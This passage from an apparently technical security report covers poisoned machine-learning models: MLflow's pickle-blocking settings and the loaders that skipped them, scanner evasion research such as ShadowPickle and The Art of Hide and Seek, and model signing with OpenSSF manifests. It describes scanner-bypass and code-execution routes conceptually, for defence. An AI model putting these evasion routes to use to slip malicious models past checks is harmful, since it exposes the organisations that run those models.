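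Access control still seems to depend on additional software. Seldon's *Integrations* lists its guide to authentication for model endpoints under service meshes, which are separate systems that manage traffic between services. Seldon's *Security* gives two encryption settings for the part of the system that manages models, PLAINTEXT and SSL. Seldon also sells an Enterprise Platform that connects to a company's existing login system, but Seldon Core alone may not include a login.

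### KServe since 2024

KServe has tightened some of its defaults, though mainly for large language models. Spolti (2026), in *Announcing KServe v0.18*, writes that the default template for the language model service now enforces the strictest of Kubernetes' three security profiles. Containers can't run as root, and they have fewer kernel privileges and can't gain more. This should block some container escapes, but not all those that exploit kernel flaws. Credit-score is a scikit-learn classifier, so it would run in KServe's ordinary service, for which Spolti announces no such default.

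Two other changes in that release do cover the ordinary service. KServe now blocks PYTHONPATH, a setting that controls where Python looks for code, so someone who can edit a service's configuration can't use it to make the server import their own modules. KServe also no longer overwrites security settings a team has chosen. Separately, teams can now keep their own caches of downloaded models; previously, a cached model was available to the whole cluster.

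In July 2025, Kubeflow, a collection of machine learning tools that includes KServe, merged *kserve enforce authentication* (madmecodes, 2025), which adds an authentication check to the gateway KServe uses by default. The basic version accepts requests with any valid Kubernetes service account token. Kubernetes gives pods such a token by default, so a malicious model might well have one and pass the check. The stricter version also separates namespaces, the sections into which teams divide a cluster. Neither version would stop someone from replacing a model in the bucket.

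Kubeflow applies the strictest security profile to its own system namespaces, but according to Kubeflow's *Releases*, user namespaces get the looser "baseline" profile. Teams normally run their models in user namespaces, so a poisoned model would get the weaker protection. Kubeflow also published a scan from December 15, 2025, that found 35 critical and 535 high-severity known flaws across 16 KServe container images. Many may not be exploitable in practice, and a flaw that appears in several images may be counted more than once.

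Some flaws affect KServe before a model loads. Aikido (2026) reported that in versions up to 0.16.0, the download helper unpacked archives without checking where their files would go, so a malicious archive could write files outside the model's folder. A data-only model format wouldn't have prevented this, because the harm came from the archive rather than the model inside it. Version 0.17.0 fixed the flaw.

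Teams can now avoid downloading models from a bucket by storing them in the same kind of package as container images, which became a stable feature in KServe 0.14, released in December 2024. Red Hat, which sells a platform that includes KServe, writes that this removes the need for S3-compatible storage. An attacker with write access to the bank's old bucket would have no file to replace, but would get the same result by taking over the system that builds the packages.

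## MLflow's setting for refusing models that run code

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach once it runs. MLflow also has a setting that can stop the code from starting, by making the loading program reject models that come with code. MLflow took more than two years to arrive at this setting and had a weaker one first. The current setting is off by default, and MLflow skips most of its checks on Databricks.

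### Nine CVEs for loading a model

On June 4, 2024, HiddenLayer, which sells AI security software, published advisories on nine flaws in MLflow, CVE-2024-37052 through CVE-2024-37060. According to GitLab's list, eight involve models. Two of those involve scikit-learn models, and the other six involve PyTorch, TensorFlow, LightGBM, pmdarima (a forecasting library), LangChain (a language model toolkit) and PyFunc (MLflow's generic Python format), with one flaw each. The ninth involves a Recipe, a template for a training workflow. The PyTorch flaw goes back to MLflow 0.5.0.

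The attacks all work in much the same way. In HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle Load on Sklearn Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (2024), the attacker hides a malicious pickle object inside an ordinary scikit-learn model and registers the model under a name. When a colleague loads it by that name with MLflow's normal loading function, the attacker's code runs on the colleague's machine. MLflow has separate loading code for each type of model, so HiddenLayer found the same problem in several files.

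HiddenLayer gave the scikit-learn flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, assuming that the attacker needs no account. That assumption holds for an MLflow server without logins. On a server where uploading requires an ordinary account, the same formula gives 8.0.

### A bug, or what pickle is supposed to do?

These are not obviously bugs, because pickle runs code by design. Any version of MLflow that still opens pickle files has the problem. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024) states that no fixed version exists for the PyFunc flaw. JFrog would call this an inherent vulnerability.

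But in 2024, MLflow saved scikit-learn models with cloudpickle unless the user chose another format. A data scientist at the bank who loads the credit-score model by passing its name to an MLflow function may never see the word "pickle".

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a trusted source. Nobody defends loading a stranger's pickle file, but a model in the company's own registry looks trustworthy even if someone has tampered with it. Users who are told to load only trusted models can't follow that advice reliably, because they can't see the tampering.

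GitLab's entries list the behavior as a vulnerability without offering a fix. They cover each starting version "or newer", with no end version, so a scanner that uses them will flag every MLflow release. A team may well start ignoring these alerts and then miss a later flaw of the same class that has a patch.

MLflow responded by adding a setting that lets users refuse pickled models. This made part of the dispute easier to settle, because if a pickle file still runs code after a team has turned off pickle loading, that is plainly a bug.

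### The first setting and the loaders that skipped it

The first setting was an environment variable, MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION. MLflow's source code for scikit-learn models shows how it works:

1. The loader reads the model's format from the MLmodel file.
2. If the format is pickle or cloudpickle, the loader checks the setting and whether it is running on Databricks.
3. If the setting is false and the program isn't on Databricks, the loader stops with an error before opening the model.

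This setting is configured on the machine that loads the model, so an attacker who can only write to the bucket can't change it. That is an advantage over a digest stored beside the model, which the same attacker could replace.

The setting only worked if each loader checked it, and some didn't. The loader for statsmodels, a library for statistical models, called the library's own pickle function without checking the setting, according to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*. MLflow fixed this in version 3.15.0. Mend.io's vulnerability database published its entry for the flaw, *WS-2026-0057* (2026), a month later, on September 1.

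A single unchecked loader could expose models of every type, because PyFunc chooses the loader by reading the MLmodel file, and an attacker who can replace a model can usually edit that file too. The bank's credit-score model is a scikit-learn model, but an attacker could label it as a statsmodels model and get the loader with no check, as long as the container has statsmodels installed.

The loader for DSPy, a toolkit for building language model programs, had two ways to load a model, and only one made the check. According to *MLflow DSPy Pickle Deserialization Bypass*, a proof of concept for the flaw GHSA-v26q-23qw-4825, the malicious code ran before an error about the dangers of pickle files appeared. An engineer who saw that error could easily conclude that MLflow had blocked the attack. The unprotected path was used for models saved with an option that MLflow's documentation recommends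 as pickle-free.

MLflow was still fixing gaps in November. The table combines the two advisories with later entries from Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, a copy of the project's changelogs.

| Model type | What happened with pickle loading turned off | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| DSPy | One of two loading paths skipped the check | After 3.12.0 |
| statsmodels | The loader had no check | 3.15.0 |
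| PaddlePaddle, a deep learning framework | The loader had no check | 3.17.0 |
| PyTorch, in the newer pt2 format | MLflow didn't validate the archive, which can contain pickled data | 3.17.0 |
| PyTorch | MLflow imported a module named in the model's files before making the check | 3.18.0 |

### Shell commands in a dependency file

A pickle check, however thorough, would not have caught a flaw in MLflow 3.8.0. According to GitLab, when a serving container installed a model's packages into its existing Python environment, MLflow copied text from python_env.yaml, one of the model's dependency lists, directly into a shell command.

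A shell treats some characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a line that should have named a package could contain any command the attacker chose. The container would run that command during deployment. The attacker didn't need to publish a malicious package or change the model itself. The release notes for MLflow 3.8.1 list a fix for "command injection via malicious model artifacts", which appears to be this flaw.

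GitLab lists a similar mistake in the MLflow code that starts MLServer, the model server that Seldon Core also uses. The code put the model's address into a shell command without checking it.

Even with these flaws fixed, an attacker can still add a malicious package to the dependency list. Since version 3.11.1, MLflow has recorded a SHA-256 digest for each package when it saves a model from a project that uses uv, a Python package manager. Installation fails if someone later publishes a different package under the same version number. This protects against tampering at the package index, but someone who can rewrite the model's files could presumably replace the digests too.

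### The broader setting in version 3.18.0

MLflow 3.18.0, released on November 4, 2026, replaced the first setting with MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION. When a team sets it to false, MLflow refuses to load:

- any model through the PyFunc interface;
- a model saved with pickle or cloudpickle;
- a model that comes with a folder of code;
- a "Models From Code" model, which is a Python file that MLflow runs to build the model;
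- a model stored where Python looks for modules, because a name in the model's files could make Python import another of those files;
- a model for Hugging Face's Transformers library that needs custom code;
- a model for LlamaIndex, another language model toolkit, if its settings name classes to import and construct.

The PyFunc rule is the strictest because it covers every model loaded through PyFunc, even one in a safe format. PyFunc loads any type of model with the same function by importing whatever module the MLmodel file specifies, so loading a model this way can run supplied code even if the weights are harmless.

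When the setting is false, a program has to call the loader for a particular type of model. The bank's serving container would call the scikit-learn loader for credit-score because that call is written into the bank's own program. An attacker could still edit the MLmodel file to name statsmodels, but the edit would no longer change which loader runs.

MLflow's own model server and its functions for scoring large tables in Apache Spark don't work with the setting at false, because they load models through PyFunc. The bank would have to write its own serving program. When saving a model, MLflow also normally loads it to work out which packages it needs. If the setting blocks that, MLflow saves only a default list, and engineers have to list the packages themselves.

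These drawbacks help explain why MLflow by default permits models that run code, which its documentation attributes to "backward compatibility". If version 3.18.0 had refused them by default, every deployment that used MLflow's model server would have broken on upgrade. But with this default, the setting protects only teams that know about it. It has one line in the 3.18.0 changelog and isn't mentioned in MLflow's release announcement.

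The old variable for turning off pickle loading still works, but it still blocks only pickle and cloudpickle. A team that set it to false in 2025 and then upgraded to 3.18.0 would also need to set the new variable, or MLflow would continue to load models that include their own code folder.

The new setting probably has fewer gaps than the old one, because refusing all PyFunc models doesn't depend on a check in each loader. The separate loaders still need checks, and version 3.18.0 itself included a fix to make the LlamaIndex loader enforce the new setting. The setting is a month old, so researchers have had little time to look for other loaders that don't enforce it. It also applies only to loading a model, not to installing the model's packages, so a malicious package could still run code.

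### What teams give up with skops and pt2

To use the new setting, a team needs models that can load without running code supplied with them. MLflow's main formats for this are skops for scikit-learn models and pt2 for PyTorch models.

A skops file describes the objects in a model. The loader builds only types that are on its built-in trusted list or that the user has approved. According to its documentation, skops supports most scikit-learn models but can't save arbitrary Python code. If credit-score used a function the bank wrote to adjust applicants' incomes, the bank would have to move that function into its serving program. A custom class could stay in the model, but the bank would have to approve it by name.

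Tree-based models may also need approval. In version 0.15, skops stopped trusting scikit-learn's internal tree types by default because a malicious file could use them to crash the program when it made a prediction. According to MLflow's documentation, most scikit-learn users will notice no change when they move to skops. But the documentation's example saves a decision tree without approving any types, which would probably fail with skops 0.15. Decision trees and models built from them are common for tabular data such as loan applications, so this could affect many teams.

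The format has also had more serious flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found some, and version 0.15 fixed another, in which loading a random number generator would run a NumPy function named in the file even though the safety check had reported nothing suspicious. The skops documentation still advises loading files only from trusted sources, but comments in MLflow's source code state that skops "guarantees safe deserialization".

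MLflow weakened the protection from skops further. In code from before version 3.18.0, the PyFunc loader read the list of approved types from the MLmodel file, in the same directory as the model, so an attacker who could replace the model could also approve their own types. The skops developers treated a similar mistake in their own update tool as a security flaw, because the tool had trusted every type a file declared and so let a malicious file run code. The bank could avoid MLflow's mistake by keeping the approved list in its serving program and passing it to skops directly.

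Saving credit-score in skops, a safer format than pickle, protects the bank only if its servers refuse to load pickle models. The MLmodel file also records which of the two formats a model uses. If the servers still allow pickle, an attacker can replace the model with a pickle file and change the recorded format to match.

The skops conversion tool has to load a pickle file to convert it, so converting a poisoned model would run the attacker's code. If the bank isn't sure whether someone tampered with version 7, it should retrain the model and save the new one with skops.

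For PyTorch models, the pt2 format stores a traced graph, a record of the operations the model performs on an example input. MLflow requires the team to supply that input as tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers. The format doesn't support models in PyTorch's older ScriptModule form. A model saved on a GPU also has to be loaded on the GPU with the same number, so a team that trains on GPUs and serves on ordinary processors can't use the saved file as it is.

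A pt2 archive can contain pickled parts, even though MLflow labels the format "pickle-free." PyTorch's normal function for opening the archive loads these parts without restrictions. When the new setting is false, MLflow first checks that PyTorch's restricted weights-only loader would accept every part. This check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later because the restricted loader in older versions has known flaws. MLflow might not run the check when the setting is at its default.

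LangChain and custom Python models can avoid pickle by using MLflow's Models From Code option, but MLflow then has to run the model's Python file, which the new setting forbids.

| Model type | Pickle-free option | Main cost | Loads with the new setting at false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | skops | No custom functions; some types need approval | Yes, with the scikit-learn loader |
| LightGBM, scikit-learn style | skops | LightGBM's own types need approval | Yes, with the LightGBM loader |
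| PyTorch | pt2 | Needs an example input; can't change devices | Yes, with PyTorch 2.10 or later |
| LangChain and custom Python | Models From Code | The model's Python file runs at loading | No |
| SHAP explainers | None | Not applicable | No |

SHAP explainers estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. If the bank used one to tell applicants why it had turned them down, it would need to run the explainer somewhere that still allowed pickle, preferably away from the applicant database.

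### Which formats are already the default

MLflow's page on pickle-free formats contradicts itself about whether they are already the default. A notice at the top says they "will become the default" in a coming release, but further down, the page says scikit-learn models already use one of them, skops, by default.

The second statement is correct for scikit-learn. In MLflow's source code, the functions that save scikit-learn models use skops unless the caller chooses another format. The release notes also support this. Version 3.17.0 updated the registry tutorial for skops, and a separate entry kept the older defaults for Databricks, which would make little sense if the defaults hadn't changed elsewhere.

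It is less clear whether PyTorch models now use pt2 by default. The notice describes this as a future change that will break some existing code, because users will have to supply an example input. A PyTorch team should name the format when saving a model, so the result doesn't depend on which version of MLflow each engineer has installed.

A new default doesn't convert existing models. If the bank upgraded MLflow and retrained credit-score, the new version would normally contain model.skops. Version 7 would still contain model.pkl, and moving the "production" alias back to version 7 would put the pickle file back into service.

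### Why MLflow skips the checks on Databricks

Databricks' main computing environment and its model serving product always load PyFunc models, pickled models, models with code folders and Models From Code, whatever the customer's settings. According to MLflow's documentation, this is because Databricks keeps models in a managed store that "protects model artifacts from unauthorized modification". The reasoning is that the code that came with a model is safe to run if nobody can tamper with the model.

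The exemption is a reasonable response to attacks like IBM's on SageMaker, because a managed store can make every change go through its own permission checks. It also means customers don't have to rewrite every deployment that uses PyFunc. But the documentation doesn't explain how the store prevents unauthorized changes, so customers have to trust that its protections are strong enough.

Even a store that blocked every unauthorized change would accept a malicious model registered in the normal way and keep it unchanged. In HiddenLayer's attacks, the attacker registers the model this way. An attacker who has phished a data scientist's login can do the same, and a data scientist can unknowingly register a malicious model from a public hub.

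The model also has to stay unchanged after it leaves the store. Shared network folders made it possible to exploit a temporary-directory flaw in MLflow, which has since been fixed. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4137* describes the flaw as particularly critical on platforms such as Databricks, where those folders are on by default.

The exemption may also cover models that were never in the store. MLflow's scikit-learn code checks whether the program is running on Databricks, not where the model came from. A pickled model loaded from another bucket into a Databricks notebook would apparently be exempt too, although the managed store never protected that file.

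A team that sets either variable to false on Databricks may not notice that it has no effect, because pickled models still load without an error. On Databricks, MLflow also omits the warning it normally shows when someone saves a scikit-learn model as a pickle. A customer who wants to refuse models that can run code needs another method, such as an approval test that inspects each new version's files without loading them and rejects any version that includes a pickle or a code folder.

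## Tests of scanners and restricted loaders on malicious models

A team with hundreds of pickled models may not yet be able to adopt the simple rule of rejecting every pickle. Two kinds of tool are meant to separate dangerous pickles from harmless ones. A model scanner inspects a file, usually without loading it, and reports what it finds. A restricted loader loads the file but rebuilds only approved types of object and stops at anything else.

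In tests from 2025 and 2026, the restricted loaders stopped every malicious model except those that relied on a tampered Python installation. The loaders also refused many harmless models. The most popular scanners missed whole classes of attack, and some raised so many false alarms that their warnings were of little use.

### How the tools decide

A pickle file normally names each function it will import, so a scanner can collect the names by reading the file's instructions without running them. Scanners differ mainly in what they compare those names with.

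ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous and passes everything else. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any function that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the models people upload, uses both kinds of list, reports functions on neither as suspicious, and leaves the user to decide.

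A denylist can't be complete because it would have to cover virtually every Python library, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). An allowlist only has to cover what harmless models use, and the company found that popular models on Hugging Face mostly import the same few things. Its allowlist includes a function only if it can't run code, read or change an object's attributes, obtain other Python objects, or start another deserialization.

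ModelTracer, a research tool, loads a model and monitors it for suspicious requests to the operating system, such as requests to start another program or open a network connection. Any malicious code runs during this test, so the machine has to be isolated and hold no useful credentials.

PyTorch's weights-only loader is the best-known restricted loader, and PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6. It checks each import against an allowlist during loading and rejects the file if any import isn't on the list, whereas a scanner's warning has no effect until somebody acts on it. The loader also reads the same pickle that PyTorch would otherwise load, while a scanner must locate the pickle in the file independently.

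Restricted loaders can have bugs too. Before PyTorch 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt memory in the weights-only loader and potentially run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*.

### PickleBall's separate allowlist for each library

The weights-only loader has one default allowlist, and many models need functions that aren't on it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function the loader doesn't allow. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

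Users can add functions to the restricted loader's list of allowed functions, but they must judge for themselves which are safe. Some libraries avoid this problem by turning the restricted loader off. The text-processing library flair does this for its own models, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, works out an allowlist for each library from the library's source code:

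1. The user names the class of model they expect, and PickleBall puts it in a queue.
2. PickleBall takes a class from the queue. If the class nominates a function to rebuild its objects, the policy allows a file to import and call that function. The types of data the function needs join the queue.
3. If the class nominates no such function, the policy allows a file to import the class itself. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.
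4. PickleBall repeats this until the queue is empty.

This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For YOLOv11, an image recognition library, the policy allows 1,816 imports and 61 calls. The call list matters more for security because every malicious file in the study had to call a function to do harm.

The analysis can miss something a harmless model needs, since Python programs can attach new data to an object while they run. When a model imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall therefore substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Often nothing does, because the missing part is a leftover training record that isn't needed for predictions.

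Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Earlier studies had collected 82 of the malicious models, and the team made the other two to get past scanners.

| Tool | How it works | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner with a denylist | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
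| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches it | 0 of 252 | 40 of 84 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loader | One allowlist for all models | 95 of 252 (37.7%) | 0 of 84 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0 of 84 |

(The paper's text says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, which contradicts the 16 in its own table.)

ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models because it doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that weren't on its denylist.

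All 95 models that the weights-only loader refused came from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two versions of YOLO. It loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. The 37.7% figure therefore depends heavily on how many models the researchers took from each library, and 51 came from YOLOv11 alone. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 refused models but failed on two text-to-speech models that the weights-only loader loaded.

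PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had designed those models to beat it. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them. One of the 84 models was probably harmless. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, inspected it, ran it in isolation and found nothing malicious.

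### Malicious pickles that scanners never found

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, looked for gaps in four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, the version of PickleScan that Hugging Face runs, and Protect AI's online service.

They first examined how five common machine learning libraries find the pickle inside a model file, which may be compressed or packed in an archive. They identified 22 routes from a model file to a loaded pickle and put the same easily recognized malicious command at the end of each. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 routes. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only the other three, and not all of those completely. The scanners had the dangerous function on their lists but never reached the pickle that referenced it.

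The team also found nine kinds of file that made scanning software stop with an error, and seven of these got past all four scanners. If the bank's approval process treats a scan that ends in an error as a pass, an attacker can get a malicious file past the scan by crashing the scanner. Rejecting such files prevents this but requires some manual checks.

Liu and colleagues collected 133 functions that could help an attacker but that a denylist was likely to omit. They found most of them with automated code analysis and a language model, searching only Python's standard library and three common packages. Protect AI's service missed 89% of the functions, and the other scanners missed nearly all. Adding these 133 to a denylist would help, but thousands of other Python packages have not been searched.

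The responses from software makers varied:

- Protect AI updated its online scanner for some of the reports and paid $6,000 in bounties, with more than 40 reports still waiting for review.
- Keras closed one of the loading routes in version 3.9.0.
- Nvidia fixed one route in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, but put off fixing another for at least a year because the fix would have made the software unusable.
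- The developers of TorchServe, a model server, said the route in their software was an intended feature.

PickleScan has needed many other fixes. Sonatype, a software supply chain company, reported four flaws that version 0.0.23 fixed. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) announced three more, all critical. One made PickleScan give a file's extension precedence over its contents, according to JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025), and version 0.0.31 fixed it.

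Updated scanners still have gaps. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested the latest versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven of the loading-route examples from *The Art of Hide and Seek*. None of the three could scan any of the examples.

The security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner PickleScan had not marked as unsafe.

### ShadowPickle's attacks through other code

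*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested attacks in which the pickle contains the attacker's commands but imports the function to run them from a source scanners don't expect: a public Python package that can run commands, an extra module supplied with the model, or a tampered copy of a standard Python module. The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each attack and compared them with 3,000 harmless models from Hugging Face.

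| Tool | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 | Public package, caught of 1,000 | Supplied module, caught of 1,000 | Tampered standard module, caught of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2,834 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weights-only loader | 54 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 907 | 953 | 821 |

The public-package and supplied-module attacks work only if the victim turns off the weights-only loader. This may be easy to arrange, because some legitimate libraries already require users to turn it off. The tampered-module attack works with the loader on, because the function's name is on the allowlist and the loader doesn't check whether the code behind the name is genuine. Even the loader's 39 catches were accidental, and it caught none after a small change to the attack.

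The tampered-module attack needs the victim to install a malicious package first. That package can often run code when someone installs or imports it, so an attacker who gets that far may not need a model. In a registry, the attack would matter most where servers install whatever packages are on a model's dependency list.

The team also uploaded sample models to Hugging Face, where four of the five scanners that checked them found nothing. The fifth, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, marked the public-package and supplied-module samples as suspicious but passed the tampered-module sample.

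Pradhan and colleagues wrote a patch that makes the weights-only loader check whether standard modules come from their usual place on disk. The patched loader caught all 3,000 malicious models, with the same 54 false alarms as before, but the team tested it only on their own attacks. They planned to tell Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits about the attacks, and the paper reports no fixes from any of the three.

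### Why the false-alarm rates disagree

PickleScan raised no false alarms in the ShadowPickle test. Qin and colleagues tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, and it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones it could scan.

Much of this gap probably comes from how each team chose its harmless models. Pradhan and colleagues left out any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged, which removed many likely false alarms from the test. Qin and colleagues deliberately included 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe. They also appear to have counted PickleScan's warnings about unknown functions as alarms, while Pradhan and colleagues apparently did not.

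The results for Fickling differ even more. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling passed 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one, but it flagged 94% of harmless models in the ShadowPickle test and 99.5% in Qin and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Trail of Bits tested a newer allowlist made for machine learning files, while the other teams used Fickling's stricter general check. Trail of Bits also took its safe test files from Hugging Face, where it had collected the files for its allowlist, so a good result was to be expected.

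Judging a function by its name alone causes many false alarms. For example, harmless YOLO models use Python's getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, and attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle would do with each doubtful function, without running it, and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like ordinary model loading. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it missed 24 of the 92 when the researchers switched its language model to GPT-4.1-nano.

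In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a classifier on how often each pickle instruction appears in a file, so it doesn't need a list of functions. It caught all nine evasive samples they took from *The Art of Hide and Seek*.

### What 10,000 scans would produce

Suppose a company uses ModelScan to scan 10,000 registered models, of which 10 are malicious. In Qin and colleagues' test, ModelScan flagged 4.9% of the harmless models it could scan and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones. For simplicity, this example assumes it can scan every file, although it failed on about a fifth in that test.

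The scanner would flag 9 of the 10 malicious models and about 490 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so 98% of the 499 alerts would be false alarms. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take one person about three working weeks and would not find the remaining malicious model.

The figure of 10 malicious models is an assumption, but the result resembles that of Ohayon and colleagues, who report that about 98% of the files Hugging Face marked as unsafe were harmless. Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see so many needless warnings that they stop reading them.

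At DITTO's false-alarm rate, the same company would get about 70 false alerts, which is manageable if the rate holds outside the researchers' own test.

### Scanning a company's own registry

All these tests used public models or malicious files made to resemble them. A private registry differs in ways that mostly help the defender. The bank knows which teams and training jobs produce its models, and it may use only two or three formats.

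False alarms also tend to cluster by library. The weights-only loader might accept all of the bank's PyTorch models if the bank used none of the four libraries behind the loader's 95 refusals, or refuse all of them if the bank used only YOLOv11. The bank would therefore learn more from a trial on its existing models than from any published error rate.

The bank can also use a much shorter allowlist than a public hub could. The credit-score job trains the same kind of classifier each time, so its pickle should import roughly the same things. The bank could record what trusted versions import and reject any new version that imports anything else. Adding a preprocessing step would trigger an alert, but one review would cover later versions too. Fickling lets users add approved functions to its list and can enforce the list during loading. It may be the more practical choice for this model, because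 PyTorch's loader is designed for PyTorch files and Kellas and colleagues didn't test PickleBall on scikit-learn.

An attacker who knows that the bank uses an open-source scanner can test a malicious file against it before uploading anything. Detection rates for old malware from public hubs are a poor guide to how often the scanner would catch files prepared this way.

ShadowPickle's supplied-module attack could also be easier in MLflow than on a public hub. On a hub, the attacker has to persuade the victim to download the extra module, whereas an attacker who can rewrite an MLflow model's directory can add the module to the model's code folder. A scan of model.pkl alone would miss it, so the bank should inspect the whole directory or use MLflow's new setting to refuse models with code folders.

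A scan at registration would have missed IBM's attack on SageMaker, which replaced the file afterward. Scanning again after download helps, and a signature can tie a scan result to one exact file. A restricted loader avoids this problem because it checks the pickle while loading it, as long as the attacker can't turn off the loader or tamper with its Python installation.

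## Model signing and the checks made before deployment

A scanner has to determine whether an unfamiliar file is dangerous. A signature lets the bank check whether a file has changed since someone it trusts signed it, which is simpler. That check would catch a replaced model.pkl even if the attacker had tested the replacement against every scanner. But common registries don't seem to make this check by default, and the tools that add it are new.

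### What an approval covers

An approval in MLflow can be just a tag on a model version, such as "validation_status:approved", the example in MLflow's overview. The overview also describes versions, aliases and records of which training run produced a model, but it doesn't mention a digest of the files or a check before loading.

Databricks requires every model version in its Unity Catalog to have a "model signature". The term could mislead a security reviewer, because in MLflow it means a description of the model's inputs and outputs. A model can have one without being digitally signed.

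Databricks also runs a hosted registry with formal approval requests. Databricks' reference page *Model Registry* shows that software looks up these requests by model name and version number. An approval there gives more assurance than a tag in open-source MLflow because, according to Databricks, registering a model copies it to a location the registry manages, so later edits to the original files don't change the copy.

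For the other platforms, the attacks are better evidence than documentation, since a working check would have stopped them.

| Platform | Can someone replace a registered version's files? | Digest of the files | Check before loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Yes, with write access to the artifact store | None mentioned in the registry overview | None mentioned there |
| SageMaker | Yes, as IBM did | An optional ETag; ModelBuilder also keeps a digest beside the model | Only ModelBuilder's, which an attacker can get around by replacing the digest |
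| Azure ML | Yes, as IBM did | Unclear | None that stopped IBM's altered file |
| Vertex AI | Not through the staging bucket once Vertex AI has read the files | Unclear | None that stopped Unit 42's file, swapped before registration |
| Kubeflow, serving with KServe | Yes, if the files are in an ordinary bucket | Unclear | None by default |

The Kubeflow row describes KServe because a digest in Kubeflow's registry can protect a server only if the server compares it with the downloaded file. No source describes any of the five platforms requiring a digital signature on models by default. A team can test its own setup by registering a harmless model, changing one byte of the stored file, and checking whether the model still deploys.

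In MLflow, SageMaker and Azure ML, an approval therefore covers the registry entry but not the files behind it. By contrast, *Model Registry Terms and Concepts* from Weights & Biases (W&B) defines a model version as "an immutable directory of data and metadata", so approving a version also approves its files. This protection lasts only while W&B's server enforces immutability, and the Weave flaw that JFrog found could have let an ordinary user take over that server. A signature lets the bank check a model without trusting the registry or the storage.

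### One signature for a whole directory

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration and any other files that belong with it.

Suppose version 7 of credit-score has three files: MLmodel, model.pkl and requirements.txt, which lists the packages it needs. The training job signs them in three steps:

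1. It computes a SHA-256 digest of each file.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a fourth file, model.sig.

The signature file also contains what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Signing doesn't change the three original files, so the format works with any type of model.

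Suppose an attacker edits MLmodel in the bucket so that it names a different loader, and leaves the other two files alone. The serving container downloads everything, checks the manifest's signature and the signer's identity, and then recomputes the digests. The table uses made-up digests shortened to four characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
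| MLmodel | 51d8 | a93e |
| model.pkl | 07bc | 07bc |
| requirements.txt | e264 | e264 |

One mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. The attacker could change the manifest to list a93e, but the signature would no longer match it, and the attacker would need the private key to make a new signature. SageMaker's digest lacks this protection because it is unsigned.

Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by deleting one configuration file from a signed language model. Verification should fail if a file is added too, because the tool makes a new manifest of everything it finds and compares it with the signed one. This matters in MLflow, where an attacker could otherwise add a code folder.

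The tool does not check any path that the user tells it to ignore. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite language models, for example, exclude files that belong to the version-control system Git. That is reasonable, but if the bank ignored a folder that its loader could import Python modules from, an attacker could put code there and the model would still pass the check.

Signing a single manifest that covers every file is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat points out that separate signatures would let users mix signed files from different releases. An attacker could pair version 7's model with version 6's requirements.txt, which might name a package with a known flaw, and every signature would be valid. The same combination would fail verification against a single manifest.

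A manifest protects only what the signer lists in it, so it should also include the templates and metadata that teams often leave unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that publishers rarely sign the whole bundle on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

### Whose signature counts

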